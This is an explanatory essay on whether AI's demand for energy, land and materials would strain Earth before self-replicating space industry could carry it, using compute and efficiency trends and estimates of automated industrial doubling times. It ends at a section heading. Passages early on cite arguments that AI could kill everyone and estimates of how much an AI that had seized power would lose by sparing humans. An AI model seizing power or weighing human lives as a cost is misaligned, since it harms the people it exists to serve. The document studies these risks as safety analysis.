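# How much AI growth would fall on Earth before space industry could carry it

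## What is being compared, and why the timing matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips that need electricity, in data centres that need land and cooling, and the factories that supply both need metals and power. If companies and governments run far more AI systems than they do now, those systems will draw on the same energy, land and minerals that people use for food, housing and industry. Several writers on the future of AI argue that this pressure need not last, because the rest of the solar system holds far more energy and material than Earth does.

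That answer matters for AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from harming people. Competition over resources is a common reason to expect conflict between humans and a large AI population, whether the AIs work for human owners or act for themselves. That reason weakens if AIs can get what they need elsewhere. The claim to be tested is that space has enough energy and material that a growing AI population need not compete for the resources humans hold on Earth.

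In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog post written with the chatbot Claude, Ugo Bardi starts from the ecological rule that two species living on the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely. AIs would live on sunlight, and would collect it with solar panels on land that people could farm. But a panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre with no night or cloud, while the best sites on Earth average about 200. Bardi therefore expects AIs to move to space and leave most of the planet to us, and he calls the competition for land "transient". He does not estimate how long it would last. Before leaving, AIs would also mine whatever minerals humans have left in the ground.

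Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, makes a more careful version of the argument in 80,000 Hours' 2024 podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Much of an AI economy would produce information, and the computers producing it don't need to be near people. A rich society that wanted to keep its oceans and deserts empty could move that work to space and run it on solar power. Shulman puts the solar energy and the capacity to shed waste heat in the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times Earth's. He presents the move as something people could choose to do, but doesn't predict that it will happen in time.

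### Size and timing

The size of space is common ground. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI would probably kill everyone, accept in If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Their objection is about timing. AI will start out on Earth, with oceans at hand for cooling and matter at hand for building, and leaving those alone costs time. (They also argue that collectors around the Sun would leave Earth short of sunlight unless the AI took care to prevent it. That danger belongs to a much later stage, when space industry is already enormous.)

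Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also measures the burden of sparing humans as a delay. It estimates that keeping people alive would slow an AI-run industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, a tiny loss compared with everything an AI could eventually reach. It allows for exceptions if an AI cares much more about the near future than the far future, or if several AIs compete in an industrial race where none can risk slowing down.

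Redwood's scenario assumes that AIs have already seized power, so its numbers do not apply to AIs that operate under law and pay for their land and electricity. The exceptions apply fairly well, though, because a company competing to sell AI labour is already in an industrial race. It has little reason to wait ten years for a power station on the Moon if it can buy a gas turbine this year.

*Interim demand* is the energy, land and materials that AI growth needs before space capacity can supply them. The *Earth share* is the fraction of total demand that Earth supplies at a given date. It is nearly 100% today. For the safety claim to hold, the Earth share has to fall a long way before interim demand grows large enough to take resources people need.

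### Three things that grow

The *AI workforce* is the number of AI copies running at once, measured by the human work they could do. As Shulman points out, copying a trained model copies everything it has learned, whereas every human has to learn from scratch. The workforce can therefore grow as fast as its owners can get more chips or run more copies on the chips they have. On some estimates, it could double in months.

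The second growing quantity is industry on Earth, which includes mines, power grids, chip plants and the factories that make equipment for all of these. A shortage of workers currently limits its growth, because an extra factory is worth less when nobody is free to staff it. Shulman expects capable robots to remove that limit. Industry on Earth also starts from a very large base. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses a figure of about $400 trillion for the world's productive physical capital.

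*Self-replicating industry* in space would be a set of machines and factories on the Moon or an asteroid that together could make copies of all their own parts. None exists yet. It would grow from a *seed*, the first equipment sent to the site. The seed's mass, its closure and the energy payback time of its power source all matter from the start.

*Closure* is the share, by mass, of a factory's parts that it can make from local materials. A lunar factory with 90% closure needs 100 kilograms from Earth for every tonne it adds. To grow from 1,000 tonnes to a million, it would import about 100,000 tonnes, a hundred times its starting mass. With 99% closure, it would import about 10,000 tonnes. At low closure, the industry can grow only as fast as rockets can deliver the parts it can't make.

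*Energy payback time* is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If solar panels have a payback time of one year and the industry that makes them doubles every year, steady growth uses about 70% of the panels' output to make more panels, leaving 30% for computers and everything else. Shulman adds that fast growth also lengthens the payback time. The usual calculation spreads the energy used to build a panel factory over the five or ten years it will run, but an industry that is to double within a year has to spend all of that energy up front.

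Self-replicating industry is different from hardware that people make on Earth and launch, such as orbital data centres. An *orbital data centre* is a group of satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power. In November 2026 the US communications regulator authorised the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to one million such satellites, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, argued in a memo that February that Earth cannot meet AI's electricity demand "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment", as quoted in Scientific American.

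Musk's memo describes both kinds of growth. Universe Today reported that SpaceX's Starship rockets would carry the satellites up, with launches every hour and 200 tons on each flight, while factories on the Moon might build and launch later ones. Fortune (2026) quoted his hope that the data centres will pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon". Only the lunar factories would be self-replicating industry. A satellite launched from Earth gets its electricity in space, but factories on Earth still make its chips and panels, as well as the rocket and fuel. Growth of the Earth-launched fleet is limited by how fast those factories can build satellites and rockets can lift them, so the fleet counts as a product of Earth's industry in the estimate.

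These kinds of growth affect one another. More AI workers could design better robots and lunar factories, and Earth's industry has to build the seed. So a fast-growing AI workforce may help space industry develop sooner while adding to the load on Earth.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The *doubling time*, T, is how long a growing quantity takes to double. After t years, the quantity is 2^(t/T) times its starting size. If the doubling time is one month, the quantity doubles twelve times in a year and becomes 2^12, or 4,096, times as large. Shulman uses this figure for a machine industry growing at that rate.

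The same formula can be rearranged to find how long growth takes. Going from a small stock to a large one takes log2(large/small) doublings, where log2 of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to equal it. Multiplying the number of doublings by T gives the time. In *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, calculated that a civilisation using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would take 779 years to reach the Sun's entire output if its energy use grew 2.8% a year. That rate means a doubling every 25 years, so the 2.2-billionfold increase takes only 31 doublings. At one doubling a year, it would take 31 years.

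Suppose a company lands a 1,000-tonne seed on the Moon, with full closure, and the industry there doubles every year. Suppose Earth has one million tonnes of comparable equipment (the real figure would be far higher). Earth starts with 1,000 times as much, and log2(1,000) is just under 10, so the lunar industry needs about ten years to match what Earth had at the start. After five years it has 32,000 tonnes, about 3% of Earth's starting amount. After nine years it has 512,000 tonnes, and the tenth doubling adds another 512,000.

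In any exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as the starting amount and all earlier doublings combined. So space industry would look negligible until a few doublings before it became large. If AI's demand on Earth also keeps doubling and relief from space comes one doubling late, Earth has to carry twice the load.

### Two errors to avoid

One error is to compare doubling times without comparing starting sizes. In the example the lunar industry doubles every year. If Earth's industry takes two years to double, it is tempting to conclude that space soon takes over. But Earth starts a thousand times larger and goes on growing while the Moon catches up. If AI growth uses the whole output of both industries, and a tonne of equipment yields the same in either place, the Earth share develops like this:

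| Year | Industry in space (million tonnes) | Industry on Earth (million tonnes) | Earth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 5.7 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 97% |
| 15 | 33 | 181 | 85% |
| 20 | 1,049 | 1,024 | 49% |
| 25 | 33,554 | 5,793 | 15% |

In year 10 the lunar industry reaches the million tonnes that Earth began with, and Earth still carries 97% of the load. The lunar industry doesn't catch up until around year 20. In general, catching up takes log2(E/S) / (1/T_space − 1/T_Earth) years, where E and S are the starting sizes on Earth and in space, and T_Earth and T_space are the doubling times. When the doubling times are close, the denominator is small and the wait is very long, and when they are equal, space never catches up.

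By year 20 Earth's industry has also grown a thousandfold, which may not be possible. If a shortage of land or a build-up of waste heat stopped that growth earlier, space industry would catch up sooner. That would not be reassuring, because Earth would already have reached the limits that the safety claim says AI growth can avoid.

Forethought makes the same point about rival economies. Two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same ratio forever. Forethought also imagines a company with $1 trillion of machines that tries to pass the $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If the rest of the world doesn't grow, the company needs nine doublings, since 2^9 is 512. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, but Forethought guesses that machines soon after human-level AI would take about a year to double, which makes it nine years.

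It is also a mistake to assume that every additional AI copy needs new power. The AI workforce can grow when its owners install more chips, which adds to the *compute stock*, the total processing capacity of the AI chips installed and powered. It can also grow when better software runs more copies on the same chips. Shulman notes that the computation image-recognition and language models need for similar performance has fallen about a hundredfold in recent years. He thinks software gains alone might multiply what AIs can do by several factors of ten.

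The AI workforce can grow much faster than its electricity use. Suppose the workforce doubles ten times, and better software accounts for six of those doublings. The compute stock then doubles four times, so it grows 16-fold while the workforce grows 1,024-fold. If chips also become twice as energy-efficient over the same period, electricity use grows eightfold. Multiplying today's electricity use by 1,024 would overstate demand by a factor of 128.

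We also cannot assume that software will keep supplying most of the growth. Shulman expects continued expansion to eventually need more hardware, whether or not software keeps improving, and from then on the AI workforce and its power demand would rise much more closely together. An AI workforce that designs and runs robots and factories also needs much more energy and metal than its chips alone require.

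The estimate uses the starting sizes and doubling times of the AI workforce, automated industry on Earth and self-replicating industry in space. It then allows for what data centres launched from Earth could take over in the meantime, and converts AI growth into energy, land, heat and materials. Projecting these year by year gives Earth's share at each date and the size demand reaches before space industry can meet it.

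## How fast an AI workforce can double

The number of AI copies running at once depends on how much computing power is running them and how much each copy uses:

number of copies = compute stock in use ÷ compute needed per copy

If the compute stock triples in a year, three times as many AI copies can run. If better software also cuts the compute each copy needs to a third, nine times as many can run. The doubling time in months is 12 / log2(g), where g is the yearly growth factor, so ninefold yearly growth means a doubling every 3.8 months.

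A simple starting guess is that compute grows 3.3x a year and efficiency 3x a year, so the AI workforce grows about 10x a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Recent data give different values for both rates.

The words "in use" matter because chips that are training a new model aren't running copies of an old one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates that the best split between training and running is about even. A company with that split could double its workforce by moving all its chips to running copies, but only once. A company's workforce can also grow faster than the world's for a while if the company gets a bigger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they have some room to do this. But the load on Earth depends on the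 world's total stock of chips, so the relevant figure is the growth of that stock.

### Growth in the compute stock

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It counts them in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The total passed 15 million in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

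That same month Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling every seven months. By October 2026 its estimate was lower, with the capacity added each quarter growing about 2.5x a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months, after growing about 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

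Both estimates track sales, but the identity uses the installed stock. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that of sales. Suppose yearly sales grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in each year after that. The stock, counted as all sales since 2022, would have grown 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. This fits the latest figure on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which is 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity in a year. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that wear out or allow for the delay between sale and installation. Wear makes little difference at this growth rate, because more than 60% of the stock is less than a year old.

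### Growth in efficiency

Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from about 3x to well over 10x. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

The 3x figure, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take from a study by Ho and colleagues, measures how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen, not how quickly models have become cheaper to run. To estimate running costs, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from "effective training compute", which is the raw computation used in training multiplied by the gains in training efficiency. It grows by more than 10x a year. They assume, very roughly, that doubling it halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability, which would make copies about 10x cheaper each year. But a 2022 result they cite, by Hoffmann and colleagues, implies that halving the running cost takes four times the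 effective training compute. In that case, a 10x increase in effective training compute makes copies only about 3.2x cheaper to run.

Most of the higher estimates are based on falling prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, with a later model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge and cost about $0.04. They put the fall at around 10x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell 5x to 10x a year. The Epoch AI page puts the fall at about 13x a year since 2023, across five tests.

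Falling prices overstate the increase in how many copies a chip can run. *The Price of Progress* explains that prices fall because software needs less computation, chips improve, and economic forces such as competition push them down. Treating the full price drop as an efficiency gain and multiplying it by growth in compute therefore counts some of the hardware progress twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly gain in computation per dollar at about 1.35x. Dividing the 13x price drop by that leaves just under 10x, some of which may still come from lower profit margins.

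In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell anywhere from 9x to 900x a year, depending on which level of performance it tracked. The fastest drops were recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last. Gains can be slower on harder tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. But each of its tokens cost more, so Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year.

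A range of 3x to 10x a year seems reasonable for growth in the number of AI copies each unit of compute can run. The low end relies on the Hoffmann rule. The high end assumes that better software caused nearly all of the fall in prices that cheaper chips don't explain.

### Copies and kilowatts

Power demand follows a different formula:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per watt

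Software efficiency doesn't appear in it. A chip draws roughly the same power whether it runs one large copy or ten small ones. (Software can still affect power indirectly, because cheaper AI labour may persuade companies to buy more chips.)

According to Epoch AI's chip data, Nvidia's A100, on sale in early 2022, provided about 0.8 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of rated power, and its B300 provided about 1.8 in late 2025, a gain in compute per watt of about 1.25x a year. Leading AI supercomputers improved at the same rate. From 2019 to 2025, their performance grew 2.5x a year while their power needs doubled each year, according to Epoch AI. The very largest data centres have improved faster. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten, according to its *AI data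 centers* page. Those rates imply a gain of about 1.4x a year.

The table uses 1.4x for compute per watt in every row.

| Inputs | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | AI workforce growth per year | Workforce doubles every | Power doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 3.3x | 3x | 9.9x | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| Latest compute figure, low efficiency | 2.6x | 3x | 7.8x | 4 months | 13 months |
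| Latest compute figure, high efficiency | 2.6x | 10x | 26x | 2.6 months | 13 months |

If compute per watt improves only 1.25x a year, power in the last two rows doubles every 11 months instead of 13. The workforce figures don't change.

Over three years, the workforce grows about 475-fold in the second row and about 17,600-fold in the third. Power demand grows only 6.4-fold in both, which would take it from 10 gigawatts in January 2026 to about 64. The AI workforce can therefore double every few months while the load on Earth doubles about once a year.

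Another recent finding raises the estimated growth in copies without adding any power. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, keeps a record of its work in the chip's memory, which often runs out before the chip's capacity for arithmetic does. Epoch AI counted memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6x in a year, against 2.6x for compute alone. Combined with the low 3x estimate for software, this gives 13.8x a year and a doubling every 3.2 months. Multiplying 4.6x by a gain estimated from prices would count some of the chip improvement twice, since better chips had already helped lower those prices.

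### How many copies there could be

Growth rates don't measure the size of the workforce. In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. A year later, Epoch AI calculated that AI chips shipped through 2027 would have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open models, which anyone can download and run.

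The number of AI copies is a poor measure of a workforce unless we also know the size and speed of each copy. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Together they would match the thinking time of 50 million people, and the effective workforce would be larger if each copy were also more capable than a person.

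These figures are estimates of capacity, and actual use can grow at a very different rate. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply that use by 4,096, which no company could supply from a chip stock that grows 2.6x a year. A company can keep this up for a while by moving chips from other work and spending more on each researcher, but growth then has to slow to the rate at which compute and efficiency improve.

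### What slows the growth in copies

Companies can use efficiency gains to run a larger model or let each copy reason for longer, instead of running more copies. If a company makes its software three times as efficient and then switches to a model that needs three times as much compute, the number of copies grows only as fast as its stock of chips.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to often run fewer copies of smarter models, because a small number of smarter researchers can achieve more than a larger number of average ones. They point out that people already tend to use models close to the best available. So the number of copies may grow more slowly than in the table while the work they can do grows faster, but power demand is the same either way.

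Memory and packaging limit how quickly companies can add chips. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and special packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. They can no longer grow much by outbidding other customers, so growth has to come from new factories.

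Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. That shift would increase the number of copies, since smaller models take less compute.

Money is another constraint. If compute grows 2.5x a year and compute per dollar grows 1.35x, spending on chips has to grow about 1.85x a year. AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. Three more years of growth at 1.85x would take that to about 9% if the economy hardly grew. Investors seem unlikely to pay for that unless AI is already earning a great deal. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year and that a large acceleration in chip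 production would require "dramatic economic changes".

Past growth rates are probably too high a forecast for the next decade if AI has little effect on the wider economy, but they may be too low if AI workers can speed up research and production.

### Whether AI could speed up its own growth

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could raise the growth rate. In the software loop, AIs do the research that makes AI more efficient. In the chip technology loop, AIs design better chips. In the chip production loop, AIs and robots build the factories and make more chips.

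The loops run at different speeds. Training a new model takes about three months. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but they need months to adopt new manufacturing technology and perhaps a year to print as many new chips as already exist. A new chip factory takes years to build. The authors expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last.

Automation would give each loop an initial boost. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much better the output gets each time research effort doubles. The best estimate for software, from separate work by Davidson and Houlden, is 1.2 doublings of performance for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

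Suppose the number of AI researchers rises in step with software efficiency. In a simple model, progress then speeds up only if efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of total research to date. At 1.2 doublings, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 11% less time. At 3.6, each takes about 40% less time than the last. At 0.4, each takes almost three times as long as the last, and the boom soon fades.

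Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the chip production loop about 80%. If all three run together, they put the chance of acceleration at about 90%. These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Phil Trammell argues in an Epoch AI report that even millions of virtual researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. In the simple model, this would mean that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output.

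The software loop increases the AI workforce on the chips that already exist, so the workforce could grow a thousandfold with hardly any extra power. Better chip technology gets more work from each watt. Only the production loop needs more energy and raw materials, and it is also the slowest to start. MacAskill and Moorhouse project that the compute available for running AIs will grow about 10,000-fold over ten years. On the same amount of hardware, their measure of total AI research effort grows about 10x a year on average without a software loop and about 40x a year with one.

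This gives people some time between the first surge in AI labour and the surge in physical demand, though the gap could be short. In the fastest scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, a software boom lasting months produces technology that greatly shortens the delays in making chips, and hardware growth starts fast.

### How much room is left

None of these loops can run forever. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further each could go, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note.

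For software, they compare AI training with human learning. A person's brain does about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and they assume that a model called GPT-6 would take about 10^29 to train. That leaves a gap of five orders of magnitude if the model learns about as much as a person. They think better data and better algorithms could beat the brain by another 4 to 12, which makes 9 to 17 in all, with a midpoint of 13. (The main text of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses 12.)

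This estimate is for training, and software may have less scope to increase the number of copies that the same hardware can run. If the Hoffmann rule held over the whole range, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude in training efficiency would mean each copy needed about a million times less compute to run. Software improving 3x a year would reach that limit in about 13 years, and at 10x a year it would take six. After that, the number of copies could grow only as fast as the hardware.

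Physics limits how far chip technology can improve, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. If one operation erases about ten bits, a joule could power at most 3 × 10^19 operations. Today's chips manage about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the current way of making chips allows only about a 200-fold improvement. At the recent gains of 1.25x to 1.4x a year, that would take 16 to 24 years.

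Their estimate for chip production assumes that energy is the limiting factor. When they wrote in early 2025, AI chips used about 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share to 10–30% would allow 100 times as many chips of the same kind. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would allow about 300,000 times as many chips, or about five orders of magnitude more. Collecting all the Sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

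If AI's power demand keeps doubling every 13 months, it would grow 100-fold in about seven years and 300,000-fold in about 20. Meeting the larger demand would require solar collectors over much of the planet, so competition with people for land would begin long before then.

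## How fast automated industry on Earth can double

Earth's mines, factories and power stations have to supply AI's extra chips and electricity, and also build the rockets, the satellites and the seed of any factory on the Moon. Their doubling time therefore limits both how fast AI hardware can grow and how soon space can take over any of the demand. If industry on Earth doubles faster, it can send a seed sooner, but the industry that grows from the seed then has to catch up with faster-growing industry on Earth.

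AI can outgrow the rest of industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's electricity. Once that share can't rise much further, AI's power supply can grow only as fast as industry builds power stations.

### How to calculate the maximum growth rate

A shortage of workers limits industrial growth today. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asks how fast industry could grow if machines did all the work and companies kept today's production methods. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

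The calculation is easiest to follow with only one product. Suppose $100 of machinery makes $80 of goods a year. Production uses up $40 of those goods as materials and energy, and another $10 goes on replacing worn-out machines. That leaves $30 for new machines, so the stock grows 30% a year and doubles in 2.3 years. In general:

growth rate = (output − goods used up − replacements) ÷ capital

Capital here means buildings and equipment. The doubling time depends heavily on how many hours factories run. If the owners run the same machines twice as long, they get $160 of goods and use up $80. If the machines wear out with age rather than use, replacements still come to only $10, which leaves $70 and cuts the doubling time to one year.

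An economy makes thousands of products and can't keep growing if it runs short of any essential one. Binder's tables divide the US economy into 398 sectors. For each sector, he uses the value of every input it buys per dollar of output, the value of every kind of building and equipment it holds, and how quickly each kind wears out. He adds public roads, water systems and power stations, which bring the total capital to about $34 trillion. He then sets household consumption to zero and finds the mix of products that lets all the sectors grow together at the fastest possible rate, called the *maximum growth rate* or Von Neumann growth rate. Mathematically, this rate is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the tables, and the mix is the corresponding eigenvector.

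The fastest-growing mix is very different from the present economy, with much more mining, smelting and building. Machinery makes up 17% of its output, compared with 1.1% now. Primary metals make up 6.7%, compared with 0.6%, and construction nearly 20%, compared with under 5%.

Robots and computers that replace workers also cost something to make. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 to mass-produce. Working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips running all year replaces about 130 workers, who each work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Robot-making and data centres together make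 up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing mix. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with round-the-clock operation would rise from about 11 months to 18.

### Doubling times with today's methods

Binder reports continuous growth rates. Dividing 0.693 by the annual rate gives the doubling time in years, so a rate of 0.59 a year means doubling every 1.2 years. The table gives his main results as doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to the row above it.

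| Costs included | Factories run their present hours | Factories run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus doubled capital costs in mining and fossil fuels | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Plus construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus consumption by people | 36 | 26 | 15 |

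Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. That gives doubling times of 9 months to 1.2 years if owners reinvest everything, and about 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume part of the output.

Construction delays slow growth because capital earns nothing while a factory is unfinished. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, an economy grows about fivefold in two years, so capital tied up in a two-year building project forgoes a lot of growth. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Materials arrive gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time.

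The consumption row is the least certain. It relies on a standard economic model of how people trade present spending against future wealth. People consume about four-fifths of US output today. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment up. If two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half, the other has twice as much production after two years.

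The method doesn't depend heavily on US data. Using coarser tables for 18 rich countries, Binder finds that industry would double in 1.3 years on average if labour were free. This average leaves out Britain and Ireland, whose statistics he considers unreliable. Germany is slowest at 1.8 years. He has no reliable Chinese figures, but he expects China's industry to grow somewhat faster because it uses more labour and less capital.

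The table is probably too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder calculates that building four times today's capital would use up most of the remaining oil, and that burning coal on the necessary scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so he also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at costs projected for 2030, the growth rate before construction delays drops from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. With nuclear power it is about 17 months. The third row of the table allows much less for leaving fossil fuels, so it fits an economy that still burns a good deal of them. A reader pointed out that solar panels need far more than four hours of storage to supply power reliably, and Binder agreed. In his later article he puts doubling times without fossil fuels "closer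 to two years than one".

### Why the first doubling takes longest

These rates apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of products. The US economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how long it would take to shift to the right mix.

He begins with a simple case. Investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The time until that sector matches the whole existing economy is

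t = ln(1 + g × k / f) ÷ g

where g is the maximum growth rate, k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and f is the share of GDP that investors put in. Because f sits inside a logarithm, it has only a modest effect. With 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, output doubles in about five years. With 0.1% it takes about twelve. Cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only seven years, because nearly all the growth comes from the automated sector copying itself.

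Binder then models the transition sector by sector, keeping consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because the economy makes so little of either compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already a large part of the economy and a power station needs a lot of capital for each dollar of power it sells. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size, and the load on Earth also depends largely on energy output.

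If factories run day and night and construction takes no time, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. With an average construction delay of half a year and half of GDP reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. With a one-year delay and only 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the machinery makers can't expand any faster. Scrapping buildings the new economy doesn't need, such as shops and offices, saves a few months at most.

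Suppose owners reinvest half of output. If Binder's 20-month doubling time applies from the first day, the economy is 64 times as large after ten years. If the first two doublings instead take 4.3 and 2.3 years, and later ones take 20 months, it is about 16 times as large. An estimate of the load on Earth that uses the steady rate from the start would therefore overstate Earth's industry fourfold.

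Binder begins with an economy in which machines can already do every job. In practice, the transition would take longer because investors would need time to redirect their money and learn to build automated factories. But companies may have moved a lot of capital into automation before machines can do every job, which would shorten the transition.

### Better use of known methods

Companies designed today's factories for expensive workers and cheap loans. When machines do the work, labour is cheap, but capital is expensive to tie up because it could be used to make more capital. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast industry could grow if owners chose their methods for those conditions, using only techniques that companies use now or used in the past.

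Automated mines and factories don't need things that only serve human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. If construction times are also cut to the fastest builders have achieved, removing these brings the doubling time to about nine months, without any other savings. Binder is more confident in this saving than in the others. Better management adds a little. Owners could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because durability matters less in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long is a negligible part of the total stock for nearly all of its life.

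Using older production methods raises the growth rate more than the savings above. Since 1947 American companies have replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per dollar of output. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate if labour were free has more than halved since then. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest equipment would suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery. He uses a computer to choose the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combined with the earlier savings, this gives growth rates of 1.7 to 1.8 a year.

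Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay. He hasn't recalculated the cost of worsening ores and fuels for the new mix of methods, and people would still consume some of the output.

Delays also reduce growth by a larger fraction as growth speeds up. In an economy with one product and a six-month delay before new capital starts work, capital that would grow at 0.8 a year without the delay grows at about 0.6. If capital became ten times as productive, growth would rise only to about 2.4 a year, four times as fast. Past a certain point, speeding up construction raises growth more than improving the machines does.

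Energy imposes a separate limit. In the fourth part of the series, Binder calculates that a solar-powered electricity sector built with present panels takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use, so the whole economy cannot double faster than every 13 months. Even after he removes the capital that serves only human workers, a solar-powered economy grows at 0.48 a year, doubling about every 17 months. The four-to-eight-month range therefore depends on fossil fuels or on solar panels that take much less energy to make.

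### Solar power that repays its energy in days

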